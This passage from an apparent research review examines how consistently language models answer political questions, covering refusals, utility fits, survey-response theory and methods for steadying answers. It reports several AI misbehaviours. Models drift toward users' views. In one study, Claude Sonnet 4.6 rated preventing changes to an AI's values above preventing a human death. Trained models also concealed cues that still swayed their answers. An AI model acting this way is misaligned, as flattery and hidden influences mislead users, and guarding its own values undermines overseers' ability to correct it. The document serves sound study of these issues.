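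The effect of size is clearer on explicit propositions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* measured the share of a model's Political Compass answers that pointed towards the libertarian left, the usual lean of language models. Guessing would give 50%. On economic questions, the share rose from 50% to 71% between the smallest and largest Gemma models and from 55% to 67% in the Qwen family. The smallest Gemma model scored about 50% in every test, so its position near the centre of the compass reflects answers with no consistent direction rather than moderate views.

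### Before and after post-training

Moore and colleagues found that base models, which have had only the initial training on text, were mostly more consistent than their post-trained versions. Llama 3 became about 60% less consistent across related questions after post-training, though it was an exception to the pattern on paraphrases. Base models were about equally consistent on every topic, while post-trained models, like people, were much more consistent on some topics than on others.

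Users of base models wouldn't necessarily see fewer flips. The divergence compares probabilities, so it can be low whether a model has a strong position or none. A model that gives "yes" and "no" an equal chance under every wording would score as perfectly consistent, even though its sampled answers would disagree half the time.

*Whose Side Are You On?* compares base and post-trained versions of three models. The middle column excludes neutral and unsure answers.

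| Model | Agreement, all answers | Agreement, clear sides only | Neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% | 0% → 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% | 3.1% → 22.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% | 5.1% → 16.2% |

Gemma looks much less consistent after post-training if neutral answers are included, but its consistency hardly changes if they are excluded. In these three models, post-training mainly increased how often answers moved to or from neutral, and did not make the models contradict themselves more often when they took a side.

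This fits Ceron and colleagues' finding that OLMo 3 leaned the same way before and after post-training. But neutral answers can't explain Moore and colleagues' results, because their main test did not offer a neutral option.

### Firm, neutral or silent

A model may give steady answers because it has a firm position, because it was trained to reply neutrally, or because it refuses to answer. A model that always gives a balanced answer can have the same average score as one that always refuses (if refusals count as neutral) or one that agrees with every user in an evenly divided group.

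*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) separated these cases in 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned view on the topic, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted an overview of both sides as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own.

The table shows the results for abortion, where 0 means it should be illegal in all cases and 10 means it should be legal in all cases. The last column gives the lowest and highest average stance across user groups, counting only answers that took a position.

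| System | Refusals | Lowest and highest average stance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers for most groups |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | No answers |

When users asked about abortion without first revealing any views, DeepSeek refused every time, so a study that only repeated that question would have found it perfectly consistent. When users had described their views and DeepSeek did answer, its average position ranged from one end of the scale almost to the other. These averages are less certain than GPT-5.5's because DeepSeek took a position in only a minority of conversations.

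Claude's steadiness on abortion also depended on the user. It took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, compared with about 3% for everyone else. On Catalan independence, Claude refused 96% of the time regardless of the user's views, while DeepSeek answered most users and moved towards their side.

Firm positions were easiest to see on questions with settled answers. All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave nearly identical answers to strong sceptics and to people who accepted the science. All six followed the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so an inability to adapt does not explain their restraint on abortion.

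*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained model gave balanced overviews of the political topics. Tam found that an internal pattern distinguishing Republican from Democratic text remained after post-training, and concluded that the training taught the model to write neutrally without removing its partisan associations. If so, a prompt that rules out a neutral reply could reveal leanings, and perhaps flips, that don't appear in ordinary answers. The evidence comes from one small model from 2024.

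The kind of task can also affect how often a model stays neutral. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six commercial models write texts such as essays and blog posts about 107 policy proposals before the Swedish election of September 2026. ChatGPT produced neutral or ambivalent text more often than the others. Across the models, the stance of the text depended on the issue and the writing task.

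Researchers can tell the explanations apart by asking a model about the same issue in several formats. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Reason for steady answers | Free answer | Forced choice | User who has stated a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm position | Takes the same side | Takes the same side | Takes the same side |
| Trained neutral reply | Sets out both sides | May take a side, and may flip when reworded | Depends on how far the training extends |
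| Refusal | Gives no stance | Gives no valid answer, or a side if pressed | May answer some users and not others |
| Tendency to agree | Agrees with the statement | Agrees with the statement and its reverse | Moves towards the user |

The tendency to agree also appears in *Whose Side Are You On?*, where the Israeli model DictaLM never consistently opposed any political group's posts.

### The largest current models

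There is little direct evidence on how often the largest current models flip. *Whose Side Are You On?* compares models only up to 14 billion parameters and suggests that larger ones might be more consistent. Two of the three closed models in POLI-SHIFT, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, are among their companies' lighter models, and the researchers switched reasoning off for all three.

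Timoneda tested larger commercial systems but varied the user's views, not the wording of the final question. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, because access to Fable would have ended before data collection did. The results show how the systems respond to different users, but not how easily rephrasing the question would flip their answers.

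Companies seldom publish the size of their closed models or release the base versions, so if a flagship model flipped less often than a cheaper one, outside researchers could not easily tell whether size, post-training or reasoning was responsible. They could still measure how often a flagship model flips by asking it each question in several wordings, repeating each wording at least 20 times with reasoning on and off, and counting neutral replies and refusals separately.

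## What changing answers show about stable values

If a model supports a policy in one reply and opposes it in the next, it is tempting to conclude that it has no values. The argument runs as follows:

1. To hold a value is to respond alike to the same considerations.
2. Language models do not respond alike to the same considerations.
3. Therefore, language models hold no values.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject or qualify one of them.

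### A value and a stance on one policy

A value is a lasting tendency to treat something, such as health or liberty, as a reason for or against an action. One value can support either side of a policy debate. Someone who cares about liberty might support vaccination certificates because organisers should be free to set conditions for entry, or oppose them because guests should be free to keep medical choices private. People can also take the same stance for different reasons, so five identical answers don't show that the same value led to each one.

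Stable values can produce changing stances when a choice is close. Suppose a woman always gives equal weight to public health and medical privacy. She supports requiring certificates for visitors to a cancer ward, where the risk to others is high, and opposes it for an open-air market, where the risk is low. For an indoor concert the two considerations nearly balance, so she may answer differently on Monday and Tuesday even though her values haven't changed. A model that changes its answer only on close questions could also have stable values.

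The first premise is therefore plausible only if "respond alike" means giving a consideration the same weight each time, which doesn't always lead to the same verdict. Counting flips can't show whether a model weighs considerations consistently, so a researcher has to make one consideration stronger or weaker and check whether the answers move in the right direction.

### What counts as the same considerations

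The second premise holds for some of the changes that flip answers but is doubtful for others. Reversing the order of the options or adding a sentence about the user's politics gives no reason for or against a policy, so if a model changes sides in response, something irrelevant is affecting its answer. But a loaded term or a built-in assumption can carry a claim about the facts, so a different answer may be a response to a different consideration. A model that agrees with both a statement and its negation may have misread one of them.

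Models can also treat relevant considerations consistently while responding to irrelevant ones. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) inferred models' attitudes to risk from their financial choices. The models responded coherently to the economic content, but adding an option that was plainly worse than an existing one routinely changed how likely they were to choose one original option over another. People make similar mistakes when a shop adds an overpriced item to the shelf. Complete immunity to such influences is therefore too strict a test of whether someone holds a value, since few people would pass it.

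### The same dispute about people

Political scientists have long disagreed about what unstable answers show. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) compared interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 35% of people switched sides between two successive interviews, compared with the 50% that coin tosses would have produced. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, though one would expect a weaker match after four years if people had gradually changed their minds. Converse concluded that some people held firm opinions and that many others had no real attitude and answered almost at random.

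In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) attributed the instability to measurement error. Survey questions are vague, and a person with a steady attitude may have to guess which listed answer fits it. After correcting for these errors, Achen estimated that the underlying attitudes were very stable. The size of the errors depended little on who was answering, so he blamed the questions more than the respondents.

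Three interviews can't easily settle the matter. Suppose the correlation between answers is 0.4 for every pair of interviews. Converse's explanation fits if 40% of people always repeat their answer and the other 60% toss a coin. Achen's explanation fits as well. If each answer is an attitude plus a random error of constant size, then under some simplifying assumptions

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) ÷ r₁₃

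where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from the attitude. Here it is 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.4, or 0.4. Dividing the observed correlation by the reliability gives the correlation between the attitudes themselves, which is 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1. By this calculation, nobody changed their mind.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, questioned whether people have a single attitude to report on each question. They proposed that a person holds a mixture of considerations and answers by averaging the ones that come to mind, which can change with an earlier question or a recent news story. Many respondents, when asked what they had been thinking about, mentioned considerations on both sides, and the answers of those who did were less stable over time.

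Their theory implies that thinking for longer should make answers steadier. If 70% of a person's considerations favour a policy, an answer based on one randomly chosen consideration supports it 70% of the time. If the person draws three and follows the majority, that rises to 78%, and with nine to 90%.

### What rerunning a model can settle

A person remembers earlier interviews and may change their mind between them. A language model does not remember other runs, so a researcher can ask it the same question a thousand times. Being able to do this with people would have helped a lot to decide between Converse and Achen, because someone without an attitude would split their answers about evenly, while someone with a clear attitude and an occasional slip would mostly give one answer.

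On this test, models seldom answer as if by coin toss, as Converse thought some survey respondents did. In POLI-SHIFT, even Qwen 3.6 27B stayed on the same side of neutral in all five runs on most prompts. In Huang and Zhang's study, all 21 runs agreed on most of the moral stories.

Consistent results from reruns are weaker evidence of a stable value in a model than in a person. An unchanged model given the same prompt computes nearly the same probabilities every time, so its split between support and opposition stays about the same whether or not it reflects a value, even for a question made of nonsense words. A more informative test is whether the split stays the same when the prompt's text changes without adding a new consideration.

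Measurement error also works differently in a model. A researcher can average out random sampling by running the same prompt more times, but the effect of its wording remains. Random noise around a steady attitude could explain why two runs disagree, but not why loaded terms consistently push answers towards the side that uses them.

Zaller and Feldman's theory is the easiest of the three to apply to models. The wording of the question, the earlier conversation and the opening sentence a model happens to generate can all affect which considerations end up in its answer.

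The comparison with people also weakens the argument that models lack values because their answers change, since instability of this size would rule out values in many voters too. Converse's respondents changed sides about 35% of the time, while two runs of Qwen took opposite sides at most about 10% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because two years of events separated Converse's interviews. But Moore and colleagues also found large models about as consistent as people when both answered related or reworded questions.

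### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for stable values. They looked for a pattern across thousands of choices between outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot, a 10% fall in global poverty and a national carbon tax in the United States. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They presented each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

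A utility function gives every outcome a number, so that the model prefers whichever outcome has the higher one. An exact fit is possible only if the preferences contain no cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Because real choices vary between runs, Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

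P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A program adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted probabilities match the observed shares as closely as possible.

Suppose the utilities of two outcomes each have a standard deviation of 0.5. If their means differ by 1, the model picks the better outcome in 92% of runs. If the means differ by only 0.2, it does so in 61%, and two runs disagree almost half the time. A model with this kind of utility function can therefore flip often between options of similar value.

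Mazeika and colleagues fitted a mean and a standard deviation for each of 500 outcomes, 1,000 numbers in all, to answers on 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs. They report that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs held back from the fit, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that chose at random. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples.

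The fit was better for models that scored higher on a general exam, with a correlation of 0.76. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports the same link between capability and coherence in a wider range of models, using choices between tasks instead of between descriptions of outcomes. It also describes another 2026 study that found only moderate coherence when researchers inferred preferences from models' behaviour.

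These results rule out random choice, but they are weaker evidence about contested policies. The outcomes range from a ceramic mug to an asteroid impact, so many pairs are easy, and a high overall score can hide errors on close ones. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to 150 American policy proposals and found that most models clustered together. The resulting map compares the models' overall leanings but doesn't show how firmly a model prefers one side of a single policy.

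Their checks on wording have a similar limit. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and phrasing, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But when outcomes differ widely in value, the correlation can stay high even if many neighbouring outcomes swap ranks.

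### Indifference, or a preference the model does not state?

The most disputed result in *Utility Engineering* concerns the value of human lives in different countries. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The logarithm makes such rates sensitive to small differences. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in b produces a rate of ten to one, and increasing that difference by 0.7 doubles the rate.

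Khan and colleagues suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking. They tested GPT-4o on the countries from that analysis, and the model ranked them only when "no preference" was not an option. They conclude that the model constructs its answers to suit the format and may have no underlying preference. However, their scores are average ratings, so they reproduced the general finding of unequal values but not the exchange rates.

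In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues expected a model to deny ranking nationalities if asked directly, and they regard the pattern across many forced choices as better evidence. They also argue that forced choices can show when a model is indifferent. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o always answered "A", whichever option came first. When the amount was $10,000 or $1,000 instead, its choice depended on the content of the options. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and it improved the fit of the utilities in many models. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between nationalities, its averaged answers should have been close to even.

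But the car example doesn't show that "A" expresses indifference. A fixed bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern, because it would determine the answer only when the two outcomes were nearly equal in value. A neutral answer is just as ambiguous, because developers train assistants to avoid taking sides. "No preference" could reflect that training, a real judgement that lives count equally, or both.

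Researchers can learn more by checking whether the preferences affect anything else the model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and compared the answers with the fitted utilities. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) set a harder test: they offered models outcomes the models had ranked highly in return for better work. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, the offers had no reliable effect. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model or shape its behaviour elsewhere.

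However, a preference can count as a value even if offering to satisfy it doesn't improve a model's work. A judge who cares about fairness, for example, should not write better judgments for a reward. For political questions, a more relevant test would be whether a model that ranks privacy highly in forced choices also gives privacy more weight when it helps a user think through a policy.

### Making one side of a choice better

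If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer that outcome when the outcome is improved. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built a test on this principle in *Incoherent Values?*. They took statements from the list in *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a ladder. An invented example would run from a ceasefire that collapses within hours, through one that holds for a year, to a lasting peace. GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps, and the researchers kept 100 ladders whose order it confirmed.

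They then compared each step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. This gave a curve of seven win rates for every combination of ladder and statement, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passed if the win rate never fell from one step to the next. For example, if a model chose the year-long ceasefire over an unrelated outcome in 12 of 20 trials, it had to choose the lasting peace over that same outcome in at least 12.

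The table shows how often curves passed for six of the models, with reasoning off and on. The last two columns show how often a statistical test found a clear trend across the seven steps.

| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
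| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The models nearly always chose the better version when they were shown two steps of the same ladder side by side. GPT-5.4 did so 99.0% of the time with reasoning off. Many of its failures therefore form a cycle. It prefers the improved version to the original and the original to some third outcome, but prefers the third outcome to the improved version.

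This is compatible with the very low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, because reversals are most likely between close options. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together, while the outcomes in a random triple are usually far apart.

The pass mark is also strict, because a single fall from ten wins to nine fails a whole curve. If two neighbouring points on a curve both had a true win rate of 50% and each trial were independent, the better one would still win fewer trials 44% of the time by chance. Ajayi and colleagues used temperature zero, which removes most of this noise but probably not all. A curve has six steps up, so if falls at each step were independent, GPT-5.4's score of 58.6% would correspond to a fall at about one step in 12. On average across all 16 model settings, a curve that never falls could account for 93% of the variation in win rates. Most curves therefore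 rise roughly as they should, with small reversals.

The test is lenient in that a flat curve passes. A model that always chose the unrelated statement, however good the ladder's outcome became, would score 100%. Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, but its curves were notably flat, and only 58.0% showed a clear trend with reasoning on. Opus also wrote the ladders, which may have helped it.

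Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the pass rate by 17 to 33 percentage points, and the smallest model with reasoning passed more often than the largest without it. Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict this if reasoning brings more considerations into each answer. But GLM-4.5 passed less often with reasoning, and in all six models reasoning reduced the share of curves with a clear trend. Some of the gain may therefore come from more one-sided answers that no longer respond to the improvements.

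Model size had no consistent effect on pass rates. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, reached 60.0% without reasoning. This conflicts with the claim that coherence grows with capability, although the two tests differ: predicting choices across a wide range of outcomes rewards a model for getting large differences right, while the ladders test small ones.

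Ajayi and colleagues also report lower pass rates for religion and personal freedom than for life and species, and suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. This is only weak evidence, because there was one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species.

### Changing the task around the choice

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same choices between pairs of options while varying the task, and collected more than 1.2 million answers. In one condition, the models received only the question. In the others, they answered it while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and reasoned briefly before choosing.

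In the first experiment, the researchers asked which of two countries was more democratic, for instance, or had better "vibes" or a more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, they compared the effect of the task with the effects of rewording and temperature.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| The task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The wording of the prompt | 3 of 30 (10%) |
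| The temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The researchers counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. About 5% of comparisons should therefore pass by chance, so the result for temperature shows no effect. The result for wording is barely higher. The task had a clear effect, changing 37% of comparisons across all five models. The direction of this effect was partly predictable. All five models ranked countries of the Global South higher than average when writing a video script, and lower when they received only the question.

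The second experiment used 50 outcomes similar to those in *Utility Engineering*, including deaths averted, sums of money and the shutdown of an AI system. The overall ranking hardly changed across the five tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between them. Still, 60.8% of outcomes moved significantly between at least two tasks, although the average move was only two or three places.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three conditions. A safety test that used only the question on its own would have missed this preference.

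Trhlik and colleagues also report that the ratio between the utilities of two outcomes typically varied by a factor of 2.47 across the five tasks. This figure compares the largest of five ratios with the smallest, so random error alone would push it above 1. Ratios also become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. The average difference between two tasks, a factor of about 1.55, better reflects the usual change.

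A preference can change with the task without being inconsistent. A journalist and a video blogger might choose different examples for their audiences without disagreeing. The models were told to reason within the task, so some changes may reflect predictions about what suits a Reddit post. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers the user expects.

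For someone who relies on the output, the difference may not matter much. If an assistant favours one policy when it drafts a news article and another when it helps with an essay, a test of either task is a poor guide to the other. Anthropic similarly reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Trhlik and colleagues cite, that the model's preferences in a narrow set of choices about its own welfare shifted substantially with who asked and how.

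### Four readings and what each predicts

These results can be interpreted in at least four ways. A model may have no values, or it may have stable values that tests measure with error. It may have a stable mixture of tendencies that produces a range of answers. Or its values may depend on the role or task it is given.

| Reading | Identical prompt repeated | Reworded question | New user or task |
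|---|---|---|---|
| No values | Any split, unrelated to answers on other questions | Answers follow surface features | Answers elsewhere are no guide |
| Stable values, measured with error | Mostly one side, unless the options are nearly tied | Small shifts in no particular direction | Same side, apart from close calls |
| Stable mixture | A fixed split, which may be wide | Shifts towards the considerations that the wording brings up | Shifts in the same way, within a limited range |
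| Values that depend on the role | Steady once the prompt settles the role | Little change, unless the wording suggests a different role | Large shifts in a consistent direction |

The strong version of the no-values reading holds that a model's answers to different questions are unrelated. This is wrong about most of the models in these studies, because utility functions predicted choices they had not been fitted to. Ajayi and colleagues suggest a weaker version that is harder to test, in which models have inherited regularities from their training text but do not value anything. People also acquire their values from what they hear and read, so the origin of a regularity can't decide whether it counts as a value. Evidence that it guides other behaviour would be more relevant, but the results on that are mixed.

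If models have stable values that are measured with error, that would explain why they hardly change their answers to some questions, such as whether the blockade of Qatar was justified. It would also explain why the broad order of outcomes in Trhlik and colleagues' experiment was almost the same for every task. But it wouldn't explain shifts in a consistent direction, such as those that loaded terms caused in Command A.

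In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) favour the view that a model's values form a stable mixture. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and described each model by the spread of its answers on ten basic values, such as tradition and achievement. Each model's answers varied around a different centre. For about half of the 21 models they present in detail, the spread was smaller than in any national population in the World Values Survey. However, one model answering repeatedly should vary less than thousands of different people, so a fairer comparison would use the spread of a single person's answers over time. Their results from repeated prompts come from a task in which models predict emojis, and provide little evidence about political values.

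Huang and Zhang's experiment supports this reading more directly. Pushback had a larger effect on the divided stories, as one would expect if a model has tendencies on both sides and the conversation strengthens one of them. This reading is also the hardest to refute, because almost any set of answers can be described as a mixture. To be informative, it has to predict a new split in answers from earlier ones, for example from the considerations that a new wording brings up.

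*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a basis for the role-dependent reading by describing a chat assistant as a model playing a character, with many characters still possible until the conversation narrows them down. The paper illustrates this with a guessing game in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies, so it had never chosen one.

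The clearest political evidence for this reading comes from tests that vary the user, such as Timoneda's conversations about abortion, in which DeepSeek's position depended heavily on the user's views. The effects of task in Trhlik and colleagues' study also support it. However, all six systems that Timoneda tested condemned Nazism, even to a sympathiser. Some values seem to belong to every role that ordinary prompts bring out, while stances on contested policies vary more between roles.

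If a character can also form by chance at the start of a run, flips on different issues should occur together. Suppose a model gives the liberal answer on abortion in 70% of runs, and likewise on gun control. It will give the conservative answer on both in 30% of runs if one character determines both answers, but in only 9% if the flips are independent. Most studies of political flips put each question in a new conversation, so they can't show which is true. A test would have to ask both questions in one run, and phrase them so that the liberal answer is "support" for one and "oppose" for the other. A model that only repeats its previous answer would then give the same answer to both, while one that keeps to a character would support one and oppose the other.

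## Ways of reducing the instability, and what they cost

A deployer (an organisation that offers a model to users, whether or not it built the model) can make the model's political answers more stable without first deciding whether the model has values. The available methods address different causes of instability.

| Method | Random sampling | Wording | Order and earlier context |
|---|---|---|---|
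| Lower temperature | Reduces it | No, and may sharpen the effect | No, and may sharpen the effect |
| Repeatable computation | Removes server differences only | No | No |
| Vote over runs of one prompt | Reduces it, slowly near an even split | No, and may sharpen the effect | No, and may sharpen the effect |
| Vote over rewordings and orders | Reduces it | Partly | Partly |
| Consistency training | Not directly | For the kinds of change in the training | For the kinds of change in the training |
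| Instructions or training to take no side | Fewer flips, if the model complies | Fewer flips, if the model complies | Fewer flips, if the model complies |

### Lower temperature and repeatable computation

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a single token and supports a policy in 60% of runs at a temperature of 1. Two users who send the same text get opposite answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). At a temperature of 0.5, the model supports the policy in 69% of runs, and the two answers differ 43% of the time. At 0.1, it supports the policy in 98% of runs, and the answers differ 3% of the time.

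The effect of lowering the temperature is harder to predict for a longer answer. Suppose a model opens with the cost of a policy in 40% of runs and then always opposes the policy. It has two other openings, each used in 30% of runs, and always supports the policy after either one. Ordinary runs therefore support the policy 60% of the time, but at temperature zero the model always starts with the cost, its most common opening, and so always opposes the policy. A low temperature can thus make a model consistently take the position it usually doesn't take.

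Some models still give varying answers at low temperatures. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered two survey questions as respondents described to them, ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 means identical answers and 0 means agreement no better than chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other.

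Making the computation repeatable removes the rounding differences that can change an answer even at temperature zero. If the service also reuses the same random numbers for every request, everyone who sends identical text gets the same reply at any temperature. However, the side that reply takes is still determined by chance, and adding a comma to the question may change it.

Neither method makes a model less sensitive to wording. If a model supports a policy in 60% of runs under one wording and 40% under another, two users who each ask with a different one of these wordings get opposite answers 52% of the time. At temperature zero, with single-token answers, they get opposite answers every time.

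### A vote over several runs

A service can generate several answers without showing them to the user, then send a reply that takes the side most of them took. The table shows how this affects the model that supports a policy in 60% of runs.

| Runs in each vote | Votes that support the policy | Chance that two users get opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 5 | 68% | 43% |
| 21 | 83% | 29% |
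| 101 | 98% | 4% |

Taking the majority answer from 101 runs can give nearly every user the same position, but it takes about 101 times as much computing. Voting needs fewer runs when the model's answers are already consistent. If the model supports a policy in 90% of runs, a vote of five cuts the chance that two users get different positions from 18% to 2%. If it supports the policy in 51% of runs, even a vote of 101 leaves that chance at 49%.

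Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of one prompt also makes wording matter more. For the two wordings with 60% and 40% support, voting over 101 runs raises the chance that users with different wordings get opposite answers from 52% to 96%. To avoid this, the service would have to rewrite each question in several ways, vary the order of any options, and vote over all the versions. It would also have to decide whether to keep a loaded term such as "illegal immigrants" in every version, which preserves the term's effect, or replace it, which changes what the user asked.

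In a related test, *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) had one call to a model write an argument for a given stance on a debate proposition, and a second call read the argument and pick the stance from five options. None of the nine models recovered the original stance more than 70% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini, neither averaging five readings with shuffled options nor adding examples improved recovery substantially. GPT-5.4 improved from 59.3% to 77.5% when the researchers told it to check its work and raised its reasoning effort. More than half of its remaining errors turned a moderate stance into a strong one on the same side, so they were not flips.

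### Training for the same answer across prompts

Consistency training teaches a model to ignore parts of a prompt that should make no difference to its answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In the first, a model answers a plain question and is then trained to give the same answer when the user also suggests a wrong one. The second trains the model to have matching internal activations on the two prompts, instead of matching words. In both versions the training targets come from the model itself, so nobody has to write example answers.

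The sycophancy tests used general-knowledge questions, not political ones. With the second version, the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, resisted the user's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 49%. Matching the words reduced sycophancy about equally well across the models and didn't lower their accuracy on plain questions.

Political questions often have no neutral wording. Removing a user's guess from an arithmetic problem leaves the same problem, but neither "undocumented migrants" nor "illegal immigrants" is the neutral form of the other. Training a model to answer questions about "illegal immigrants" as it answers those about "undocumented migrants" would give everyone the answer associated with one side's vocabulary.

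Another method can do without a plain version. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained models to show a chosen behaviour equally often under different prompts, and left the rest of the answer free. The model generates many answers to each prompt, and each answer earns

reward = −(p − target) × (t − p)

where p is the share of answers to that prompt that show the behaviour, and t is 1 if this answer shows it and 0 if not. Suppose a model supports a policy in 80% of runs under one wording and 40% under another, and the target is the average, 60%. Under the first wording, a supporting answer earns −0.04 and an opposing one 0.16, so training makes opposition more common. Under the second, it makes support more common.

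If training succeeds, two users who word the question differently get opposing answers 48% of the time instead of 56%. But two users who both use the first wording also get opposing answers 48% of the time, up from 32%. The method gives each answer the same odds under both wordings, but the answer is still drawn at random. Imran and colleagues describe using an average as the target, but their experiments used a plain question.

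Those experiments, also outside politics, tested two open models on exam questions with misleading cues. The researchers trained the models against one type of cue and tested them on five others. For Llama 3.1 8B, copying whole answers and matching rates worked about equally well on the new cues. For GPT OSS 20B, only rate matching reduced their average effect. Copying whole answers also made both models less likely to mention a cue when it still changed their answer. A model trained this way on political prompts might still be influenced by a loaded term while giving the reader fewer signs of it.

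Consistency training can also reinforce bad behavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to confirm users' arithmetic until the models confirmed wrong answers too, then applied seven consistency methods. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of training runs reduced the sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues probably got better results because their models mostly gave good answers to the plain questions, which gave the training good answers to copy.

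Africa and Mani also prove that if bad answers tend to score higher, generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one makes bad answers more common, and that the effect grows with the number of answers generated. The proof works for any property an answer either has or lacks, including support for a policy. So if a model is more confident when it argues for one side, training it on its most confident answers will push it further towards that side.

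### One side for everyone

A vote or a lower temperature reduces disagreement between a model's answers by making more of them follow its lean. Suppose every supporting reply moves its reader one step towards a policy and every opposing reply moves its reader one step away. If 60% of single runs support the policy, the average reader moves 0.2 steps towards it (0.6 − 0.4). If each reply is instead the majority answer from 101 runs, the average reader moves 0.96 steps. The vote makes the model's average influence almost five times as large, although its lean is unchanged.

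Taking the majority answer from repeated runs would usually improve accuracy on a factual question, because if a model is right more often than wrong, the majority is right more often than a single answer. A contested question has no agreed answer, so the majority answer reflects whichever side the model's training happened to favour.

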